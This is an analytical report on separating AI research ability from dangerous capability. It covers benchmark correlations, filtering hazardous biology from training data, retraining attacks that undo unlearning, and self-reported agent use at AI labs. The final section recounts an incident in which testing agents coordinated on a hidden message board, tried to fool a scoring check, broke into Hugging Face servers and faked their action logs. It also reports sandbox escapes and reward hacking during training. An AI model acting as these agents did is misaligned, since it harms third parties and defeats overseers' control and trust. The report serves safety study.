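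Estimates of how much the general factor explains depend heavily on the choice of models and tests. Krakauer found that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, while Ilić and Gignac had earlier put the figure at about 66% for 591 models. Researchers also disagree about whether there is only one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found one.

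Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% once developers began releasing models that reason at length. A real decline would be good news for separating skills, but the 64% comes from just four models, and four models with unrelated scores would give around 60% by chance. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

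### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) directly compared hazardous knowledge with general capability in *Safetywashing*. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability improvements as safety progress, so they measured how closely safety benchmarks followed capability. They used the first principal component of scores on 12 capability benchmarks as each model's capability score, then ranked 26 chat models by this score and by their results on safety benchmarks.

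One of these was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Hazardous knowledge correlated with general capability at 0.88 in biology, 0.81 in chemistry and 0.86 in cybersecurity. (Ren and colleagues report these figures as negative because they count less hazardous knowledge as a better score.) Scores on GPQA, a science test, correlated with general capability at 0.78. Among these models, hazardous knowledge was therefore at least as closely correlated with general capability as ordinary scientific knowledge was.

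The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its models ranged from half a billion weights to well over a hundred billion, and such a wide range makes scores on almost any two tests correlate. WMDP also measures knowledge rather than the ability to use it, and its questions are easier to guess than they should be. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of the correlation may come from better models being better at guessing.

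Later work supports part of the finding. In 2026, researchers extended Epoch AI's index from one skill to four. WMDP's biology and chemistry questions mostly depended on the same skill as GPQA and FrontierMath, while long computer tasks depended on another. This suggests that hazardous scientific knowledge is hard to distinguish from general scientific knowledge, but that a model can have a lot of both and still be a weaker agent. But the researchers had results for only 6% of possible model-test pairs, and they had to add assumptions before repeated runs produced the same four skills.

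### Measuring the size of the gaps

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are, and suggest three kinds of list on which to compare models: cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning; practical skills, such as coding and persuasion; or the tasks people use the models for. A list of practical skills seems most useful for separating research from danger, because running an experiment and breaking into a network may draw on the same reasoning and memory.

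For each task, z is the number of human standard deviations by which the model's score is above or below the human average. Each z is limited to between −3 and 3 so that one very large strength doesn't dominate the index. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's z values.

Morris and colleagues illustrate J with an example that has only two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above people on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below on visual puzzles, so its J was 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above people on both, at 2.29 and 0.47, and its J fell to 0.91. The newer model's skills were more even because the weaker one improved more. The example is only an illustration, and the mathematics score compares the models with experts, while the puzzle score compares them with people in general.

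J can't show whether a model is safe. A model two standard deviations above people at research and one below at hacking has the same J, 1.5, as a model with those scores reversed. The limit of 3 can also hide uneven skills, because a model far beyond people at everything would have a J of zero.

Morris and colleagues think that a very uneven model might be less likely to escape human control, because it would need people to make up for the skills it lacks, but that it might cause more accidents if it were brilliant at coding and had little common sense. The most useful number for finding out whether research ability can be separated from danger is the difference between a model's research score and its danger score.

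### An illustrative example of a lag

The following example uses invented numbers to show how large that difference could be when research and danger are closely linked. Suppose that a research score R and a danger score D both depend on a shared factor G:

R = 0.9G + r

D = 0.9G + d

R, D and G each have a standard deviation of 1. The loading, 0.9, is the correlation between each score and the shared factor. The terms r and d are the parts of each score unrelated to the other score, and each has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or a standard deviation of about 0.44.

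The correlation between research and danger is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Ren and colleagues cite a correlation about as high between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college entrance exams. Subtracting the danger score from the research score cancels the shared factor and leaves r − d, which has a variance of 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38 and a standard deviation of about 0.62.

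Suppose the shared factor rises by one standard deviation a year, which raises both scores by 0.9. If a model's danger score is 0.62 behind its research score, later models with the same gap will reach the danger threshold 0.62 / 0.9 = 0.69 years after the research threshold, or about eight months. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one model in six has a lag at least this long, and just as many have a danger score at least 0.62 ahead of their research score.

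Eight months could be enough time to do some useful safety research, so a correlation of 0.81 is compatible with the middle version of the claim, in which research automation arrives before serious danger. This assumes that both thresholds are equally high. If automating safety research required a score one standard deviation higher than causing serious harm did, the same model would become dangerous about five months before it could do the research.

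The strong version, in which research ability keeps growing while danger doesn't, is much less plausible. For danger to stay flat while the shared factor rises, d would have to fall by 0.9 a year, or about two of its standard deviations. After three years, the model's danger would be about six standard deviations below what its general ability predicts. Ordinary variation between models would not produce such a gap, so a developer would have to create it on purpose and widen it every year.

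The lag could be longer if research and danger were less closely linked. Epoch AI found that a general factor explains half of the variation, which corresponds roughly to loadings of 0.71 rather than 0.9. Research and danger would then have a correlation of 0.5, and the typical lag would be about 17 months. That is probably an overestimate, because some of the remaining variation is noise in the tests, and a model that scores low on a danger test by chance is no safer.

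### What different training could change

These correlations describe models that developers trained in similar ways, on much of the same internet text and with the same commercial aims. Suppose every school in a country taught French and German, and some taught both better than others. Pupils' marks in the two languages would be closely correlated, but a school could still choose to teach only French.

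Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. In a contingent world, developers could separate research ability from danger if they stopped working on the dangerous abilities.

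Epoch AI sees a bit of evidence for the contingent world in Claudiness, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. An older example is AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go and couldn't do anything else. It shows that a system can be superhuman at one task without having any dangerous abilities, but Go requires far fewer skills than research does.

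Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, also argue that models are uneven because they improve where training data and tests are plentiful and stay weak where these are scarce. For example, people rarely write down how they notice that an approach is failing and change course, so models have little to learn this from. In late 2025, Mineault and colleagues asked leading models to build an app for practising simple chess endings. The models wrote good code for the board but often set up impossible positions, and didn't check them with the chess software they had already loaded.

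If Mineault and colleagues are right, developers should be able to create a weakness by leaving material out. Their view also implies that benchmarks may measure research judgment poorly, because few of them test the skills it requires. A general factor calculated from those benchmarks can't show whether judgment rises with other skills.

### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

Filtering training data is the most direct test of whether an otherwise capable model can lack a dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and identical except that some learned from data without material related to biological threats. The researchers used the kind of knowledge that WMDP tests, such as how viruses change and how laboratories modify them, as a stand-in for dangerous information.

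Their filter first searched each document for words from a long list, such as "pathogen". It kept documents with fewer than two of these words, which made up more than 90% of the total. The researchers tried two ways of handling the rest. The stricter one removed them all, about 8% of the original training text. The more careful one, which they used only in the last stage of training, had a small AI model judge whether each document was really about the unwanted subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

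The filtered models learned much less of the unwanted biology, and they did no better than chance on a version of the test where they couldn't compare the possible answers. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

This small loss in performance is encouraging, but the tests left out the subjects most likely to be affected. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology, but excluded virology and medical genetics because these overlap so much with the material they had removed. Whether a dangerous skill can be removed without harming research depends on the kind of research. A filtered model might be fine for alignment research, which rarely needs virology, but much less useful to someone developing a vaccine.

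O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the unwanted biology by training them on about 300 million tokens of it for 10,000 steps, but the models remained resistant to learning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. In July 2026, an international group of safety researchers described careful selection of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a published model.

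The 300 million tokens are only about one part in 1,800 of the original training text, and the attack took 17 hours on two chips. Someone able to do this could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be the bigger obstacle, since the harmless WMDP questions and documents alone cost more than $200,000 to produce. That obstacle would matter less to a government with its own experts.

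The models were also small and weak by the standards of 2025. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical knowledge, again as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, out of the training data for models covering a hundredfold range of scale. Filtering became more effective with scale, which eases the worry that larger models could work out the missing facts from whatever remains. In the largest models, learning medicine took about 7,000 times as much computing power with filtering as without it.

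Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, but reduced ability in other subjects less, presumably because a document that mentions medicine can also contain plenty of useful text about something else. They could still train the filtered models to behave properly when asked about medicine.

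### Looking up what is missing

A model that hasn't learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and both filtered and unfiltered models could answer them well when given the relevant summary. Research agents need to search the literature, so giving a filtered agent web access could restore much of what the filter removed.

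O'Brien and colleagues point out that if harmful information is that easy to find, a malicious person could look it up without the model. This reply is reasonable for simple facts, but it is weaker when the person wouldn't understand what they found or when the agent is acting on its own. Web access can also help a developer control who gets the information. The developer could keep hazardous knowledge out of the model and give only trusted biologists access to a database that contains it.

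O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This worked no better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the test. They suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with the subject in general, which helped them guess.

### Whether a skill is missing or only hidden

Most safeguards leave the dangerous ability inside the model. A model trained to refuse still retains the knowledge, and a clever prompt or further training can often get the model to reveal it. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests doesn't change the model. GPT-6 Astra's refusals likewise lowered its score on OpenAI's laboratory questions without reducing its knowledge.

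Unlearning is an attempt to remove an ability a model already has. One of the better methods, circuit breaking, uses further training to scramble the model's internal activity when it processes harmful material while leaving its other activity alone. At first this worked about as well as filtering. It also stopped models from answering many of the questions when they were given the relevant summary, which filtering couldn't do.

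But circuit breaking soon failed when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further, even on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The models can hardly have learned the hazardous biology from those articles, so they must have had it all along. The filtered models' scores didn't change under the same training.

How quickly an ability returns with training is a good test of whether a safeguard removed it or only hid it. The ability was only hidden if a few dozen training steps restore it, and was probably missing if the model learns the subject about as slowly as one that has never seen it. Circuit breaking and filtering together resisted some attacks better than either did alone, but none of the combinations worked when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the relevant text.

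The difference between a model that lacks a dangerous skill and one that refuses to use it matters most for staff and agents with access to an unrestricted version, and for published models, because anyone can download and retrain them. When a customer can only send messages to a well-monitored model, a reliable refusal may give much the same protection against misuse as a missing skill.

### Whether the same could work for hacking

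O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but less well for general tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, some of the resulting models were easier to trick into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to recognize such behaviour to avoid it.

This distinction suggests that general skills such as coding and planning would be much harder to remove than specialist knowledge. The experiments on biology and medicine support the claim about knowledge. Neither team tried to remove coding or planning, so the claim about skills rests on reasoning about what hacking involves.

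A developer could remove descriptions of known software flaws, working attack code and guides to avoiding detection. Skill at avoiding detection seems a good candidate for removal, since most research doesn't need it and Astra was already relatively weak at it. But the model would still learn to read unfamiliar code, find mistakes in it and run programs to see what happens. An agent needs these skills for ordinary software research, and can also use them to find flaws nobody has described before. A target's code and documentation would also supply some of the missing facts, much as the summaries did in the biology experiment.

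Filtering would also be less precise. Two words from a list were enough to flag a document as possibly dangerous biology, but words such as "password" and "permission" appear throughout ordinary programming. Removing every document about security might produce a research agent that writes insecure software or can't help design the safeguards meant to contain other agents.

Developers could also leave hacking out of the later stage of training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. In Epoch AI's contingent world, a model that never practised hacking would fall behind at it, whereas in the deep world, practice at ordinary coding would improve its hacking anyway. OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models fit the deep world slightly better, since they were almost equally good at attacking browsers despite their different ratings for AI self-improvement. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much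 each model practised hacking, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful material by August 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Anthropic has also restricted research ability rather than harmful material in one model, by limiting Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research.

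A fair test would use two models that were identical except that one was trained without any security texts or exercises. Researchers would compare them on ordinary debugging, running experiments and finding new flaws in software, then give both web access and a few thousand steps of further training. If the restricted model stayed good at research and bad at hacking, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models, that would be the best evidence so far for the strong version of the claim.

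## Records of how AI laboratories use agents in research

An AI company can benefit from agents that are bad at some parts of research, because its staff can do those parts themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released figures that help show how this works in practice. The figures describe real projects rather than tests, but most are self-reported. Each company chose what to measure and publish, and outsiders can check very little of what was published.

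### How OpenAI counts a success

In the basic method OpenAI described in September 2026, an AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. It left out any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

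These rules probably favour verifiable tasks. A program that crashes has clearly failed, but it's much harder to tell whether an agent gave good advice about which experiment to run next. The classifier may also miss some of the same errors that the agents miss, and so count some flawed work as successful.

The September success rates included tasks in which a person had stepped in to help. In November, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

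OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents as the agents improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This could greatly affect the average success rate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring jobs and 25% for jobs writing inference code. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the average rises from about 36% to 57%, although the agents haven't improved.

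Changes in the tasks researchers delegate could also hide some of the agents' improvement. OpenAI had noticed by September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this bias, but some three-hour tasks are much harder than others.

The rates for particular jobs, from OpenAI and iXBT, vary more than the averages changed in seven months:

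| Job | Success without human help |
|---|---:|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

TechRadar gives OpenAI's rates for broader kinds of work between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents were therefore better at monitoring, explaining and answering than at building. Monitoring jobs may be simpler than the others, so the table doesn't compare equal amounts of work.

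The 29% for building environments, the sets of simulated tasks in which developers train or test a model, is especially relevant to safety research. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did well partly because people had already chosen good tests for them. If agents are poor at building such tests, people will have to keep doing much of the work that makes alignment problems suitable for agents.

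### What people still contribute

Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the text the agents produced. That reflects how researchers chose to use the agents, which may differ from what the agents could do.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had found key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but only began to work well after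 Codex suggested a change.

Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring said that people had come up with all the ideas they named for both models. By then, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity. This counts against the middle version of the claim, that research automation comes before serious danger, because the model reached a severe danger threshold while the main ideas in safety monitoring at OpenAI still came from people.

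These are researchers' own accounts of who deserves credit, which is hard to divide when an idea works only after someone else improves it. Some of the researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced sloppy work that needed close review. But one pretraining researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

OpenAI staff also recorded 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, partly because the company hired people and partly because existing researchers moved into the area. The growth was fastest after the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI evidently couldn't meet its new needs with agents alone, though agents may still have been useful for safety research, since a company might want both more staff and more agents.

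### How much researchers value the help

OpenAI asked 101 research staff, in separate questions, what share of their team's members and what share of its computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the members and 30% of the computing power. If a team does equally well with 60% of its people and agents as with all its people and no agents, the agents make each remaining person as productive as about 1.7 people without agents. The same reasoning for computing power gives a factor of about 1.4. The trades were hypothetical, and the staff did not have to make them.

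In a smaller survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

In May, each researcher's agents ran for a total of about four hours per calendar day. By October this had risen to about 46 hours, which is possible because many agents run at once. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top 10% each used at least $23,000 worth.

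Agent use rose much more than any measure of OpenAI's progress. OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's figure for leading models since late 2024 was 14 points a year. The two indexes combine different benchmarks, so the difference is weak evidence that OpenAI sped up. Some of the extra agent time may have gone into work of little value, or the benefits may not have reached finished models yet.

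### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside examination of research inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published the study on 5 November. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined private data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

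METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it estimated 1.4.

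METR gives two possible reasons for that lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may not have doubled.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but considered this very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice.

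Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much came from AI. The two findings could both be partly right, because research spending also pays for staff and experiments, and ruling out training computing power as the cause doesn't rule out increases in those.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them rather than by contributing entirely on its own, though METR saw some signs that independent contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR had found AI unable to make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

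### Why staff report much larger gains

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People answered with little effort, and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

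Amdahl's law shows how the two figures could fit together. If agents make 55% of the work 12 times faster and don't affect the rest, the whole project goes about twice as fast. The other 45% then takes about nine-tenths of the total time, so further improvements in what agents already do well would help very little, while better research judgment could help a lot.

Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every economic model he tried. But he assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

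In a survey that METR published in May 2026, participants said that AI tools had made their work three times as fast at the median but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, which gives some idea of how much speed can exaggerate benefit. METR had expected speed gains to exceed value gains, and saw reasons to doubt that even the value gains were as large as participants said.

### What Anthropic removed

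Anthropic had the right to remove private information from METR's published study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and make the danger worse by helping other companies go faster. This is a real problem for anyone who wants openness about AI research, but Anthropic would have a commercial reason for secrecy even if there were no danger. The redactions also prevent outside experts from checking whether the missing evidence really supports METR's estimate.

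Some readers put more weight on METR's access, including the blogger thezvi, who thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. But METR said much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

### Work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's figures from before METR's study seem to support a different conclusion. In September 2026, the company reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The measure counts work that Claude leads while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

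This measure of who does the work can't replace METR's estimate of how fast the models improve, or vice versa. Even if Claude instantly finished the 26% of the work it leads and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. If AI did double the pace, much of the gain must have come from help with the remaining 74%, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. Claude could also lead a large share of the work without speeding up progress, for example by running experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

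In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

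KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the public report to have understated the acceleration overall. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "below two" misled readers about how close the estimate was.

Anthropic's August report covered the models of July, while METR's main estimate was for October and included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the last of these finished training in September or October. A document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and adding the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Because the increase came from including more models, it doesn't by itself show that AI had become more helpful in the meantime.

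### Whether real work lags behind benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how well agents do real research. Using OpenAI's figures and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, he estimates that agents succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes his upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and faults in the agents' tools.

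Forecasts based on benchmark scores gave lengths of about six hours instead of nine minutes for Google (41 times as long) and nearly nine hours instead of 16 minutes for OpenAI (33 times as long). Naam also found that the length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts suggest. Google has published data for only one period, which is too little to calculate a trend.

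Part of the gap comes from whose time people measure. METR measures tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, but a specialist who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts that METR and other forecasters expected a difference for this reason. If this difference accounts for the full factor of ten, the remaining gap is about three to four times, which is still large but small enough that other differences between the tasks could explain much of it.

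The result also depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and the middle of that range, three hours, is about 11 times as long as 16 minutes. One could therefore describe the same agents as reliable for a quarter of an hour or as having an almost even chance at half a day's work. The shorter figure is more useful for deciding what to leave unsupervised, but the longer one may matter more to a researcher who checks every result.

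Naam's evidence is strong against the claim that agents can already do long research projects alone. It is weaker against METR's claim that agents speed up research, because an assistant can do that without being reliable. But his criticism applies to the benchmark index METR used, which may rise quickly while agents improve more slowly at messier research.

### Faster research with unreliable agents

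An unreliable agent can save time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. With a 46% chance of success, the researcher spends 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours on average, and works about 1.4 times as fast as without the agent. At 79% the researcher works about 2.7 times as fast, and at 25% only 1.1 times. In this example, the agent saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in six.

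A researcher who knows which jobs an agent does well can do even better by delegating only those. But the calculation assumes that checking is quick and catches every failure. If the researcher missed one failure in five at the 46% success rate, about 19% of the accepted results would be wrong. That might be tolerable when the results are small efficiency improvements, since later tests would probably reveal the mistakes. It would be much more worrying in a study that a developer used to decide whether a model was safe.

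The weak version of the claim is that some current model helps with research while staying below danger thresholds. These records support the first part, that a model helps with research. They give less support to the second, because by October OpenAI's researchers may well have been using models that the company had rated Critical in cybersecurity.

Anthropic's models from July are a better candidate, at least for the danger of faster AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, they were useful and still fairly safe, though not below every threshold.

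A lack of autonomy gives little protection against this danger, because a model that can't run a research project alone can still help people build a more capable successor sooner. METR had raised this point before its study of Anthropic's research, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which criticized an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

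Companies may also find it hard to slow down by restricting one model. When OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The restriction reduced the danger from experiments with Astra, but the total computing power used for reinforcement learning hardly changed.

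## Incidents in which agents took harmful actions outside their tasks

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and they were taking a test that should have kept them off the internet. Earlier tests on simulated networks had already weakened the argument that an agent that fails at many research tasks is probably too clumsy to do much harm in the real world, but those networks had no defenders.

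### An impossible test

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent passes by retrieving a "flag", a piece of hidden data, and the instructions allow it to use only one specified flaw. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, some with enough budget to run for days. It had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

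According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol drove most of the attack. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. About 5% of the agents involved used GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests. These made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents given one of these tasks had plenty of time to work on it, but probably no legitimate way to pass.

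*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, reconstructs what happened next from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. One agent realized it could leave messages in a system that supplied software to all the agents. Roughly 1,200 agents found this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

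### From the message board to Hugging Face

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They thought this wouldn't be enough, because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect a second check on how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the check.

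The agents divided up the work, and one agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. An agent whose budget was running out could pass its notes to another with more time left, so the limits of a single agent mattered less. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

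On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents sought Hugging Face's private data because it might show how the scoring worked. By the following afternoon, one of them could run its own commands on a Hugging Face server. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that processed datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one machine, gained administrator access to a connected group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

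Much of this resembled ordinary software research. The agents read unfamiliar code, ran experiments, reproduced each other's results and shared tools. They got in even though their judgment was often poor, as it was on open research questions. They predicted from very little data when their machines would restart, and were wrong. Some thought Hugging Face might be running part of the test, and the investigators couldn't determine whether they had good reason to think so.

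### How the attack ended

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed several chances to act. On 27 June, staff followed a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using a message board, but decided that the run didn't have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the shared software system offline. OpenAI fixed the flaw it found and restarted its cyber tests three days later. The alert that finally revealed the problem came on 19 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's research computers.

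METR had found earlier in the year that agents were weak at stealth, and these agents weren't very stealthy either. At least 96 of them faked parts of the record of their own actions, but only in small, obvious tests. Because the agents were poor at stealth, OpenAI had several chances to catch them. It missed those chances, so the agents' poor stealth did little to protect Hugging Face.

### Why the agents joined in

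On 29 July, before the full reports came out, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The evidence supports the employee's claim better than Fortune's. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI emphasizes the search for answers more, but an agent could easily have pursued both.

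The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part because it thought the activity was malicious. A third stopped a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset. Such restraint was rare, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person.

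These findings depend heavily on AI analysis, because the records were far too long for people to read in the time available. Over six days, the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI analysis, mostly by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two datasets, and some described malicious actions too charitably. The investigation is an example of useful but unreliable automated safety research. Wijk and colleagues couldn't have done it in six days without agents, but they think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes.

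### Similar behavior in ordinary work

OpenAI's agents did similar things on other tasks, which makes the attack harder to dismiss as a product of cyber testing. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried to break through the system that separated it from the internet, and failed. A few days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Another agent searched for the same file using someone's exposed Hugging Face credentials.

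OpenAI also found cases where training had rewarded this behavior. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the setup, copied the original and received a reward. Another took control of its machine because it had no other way to set the time on a social media post. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack.

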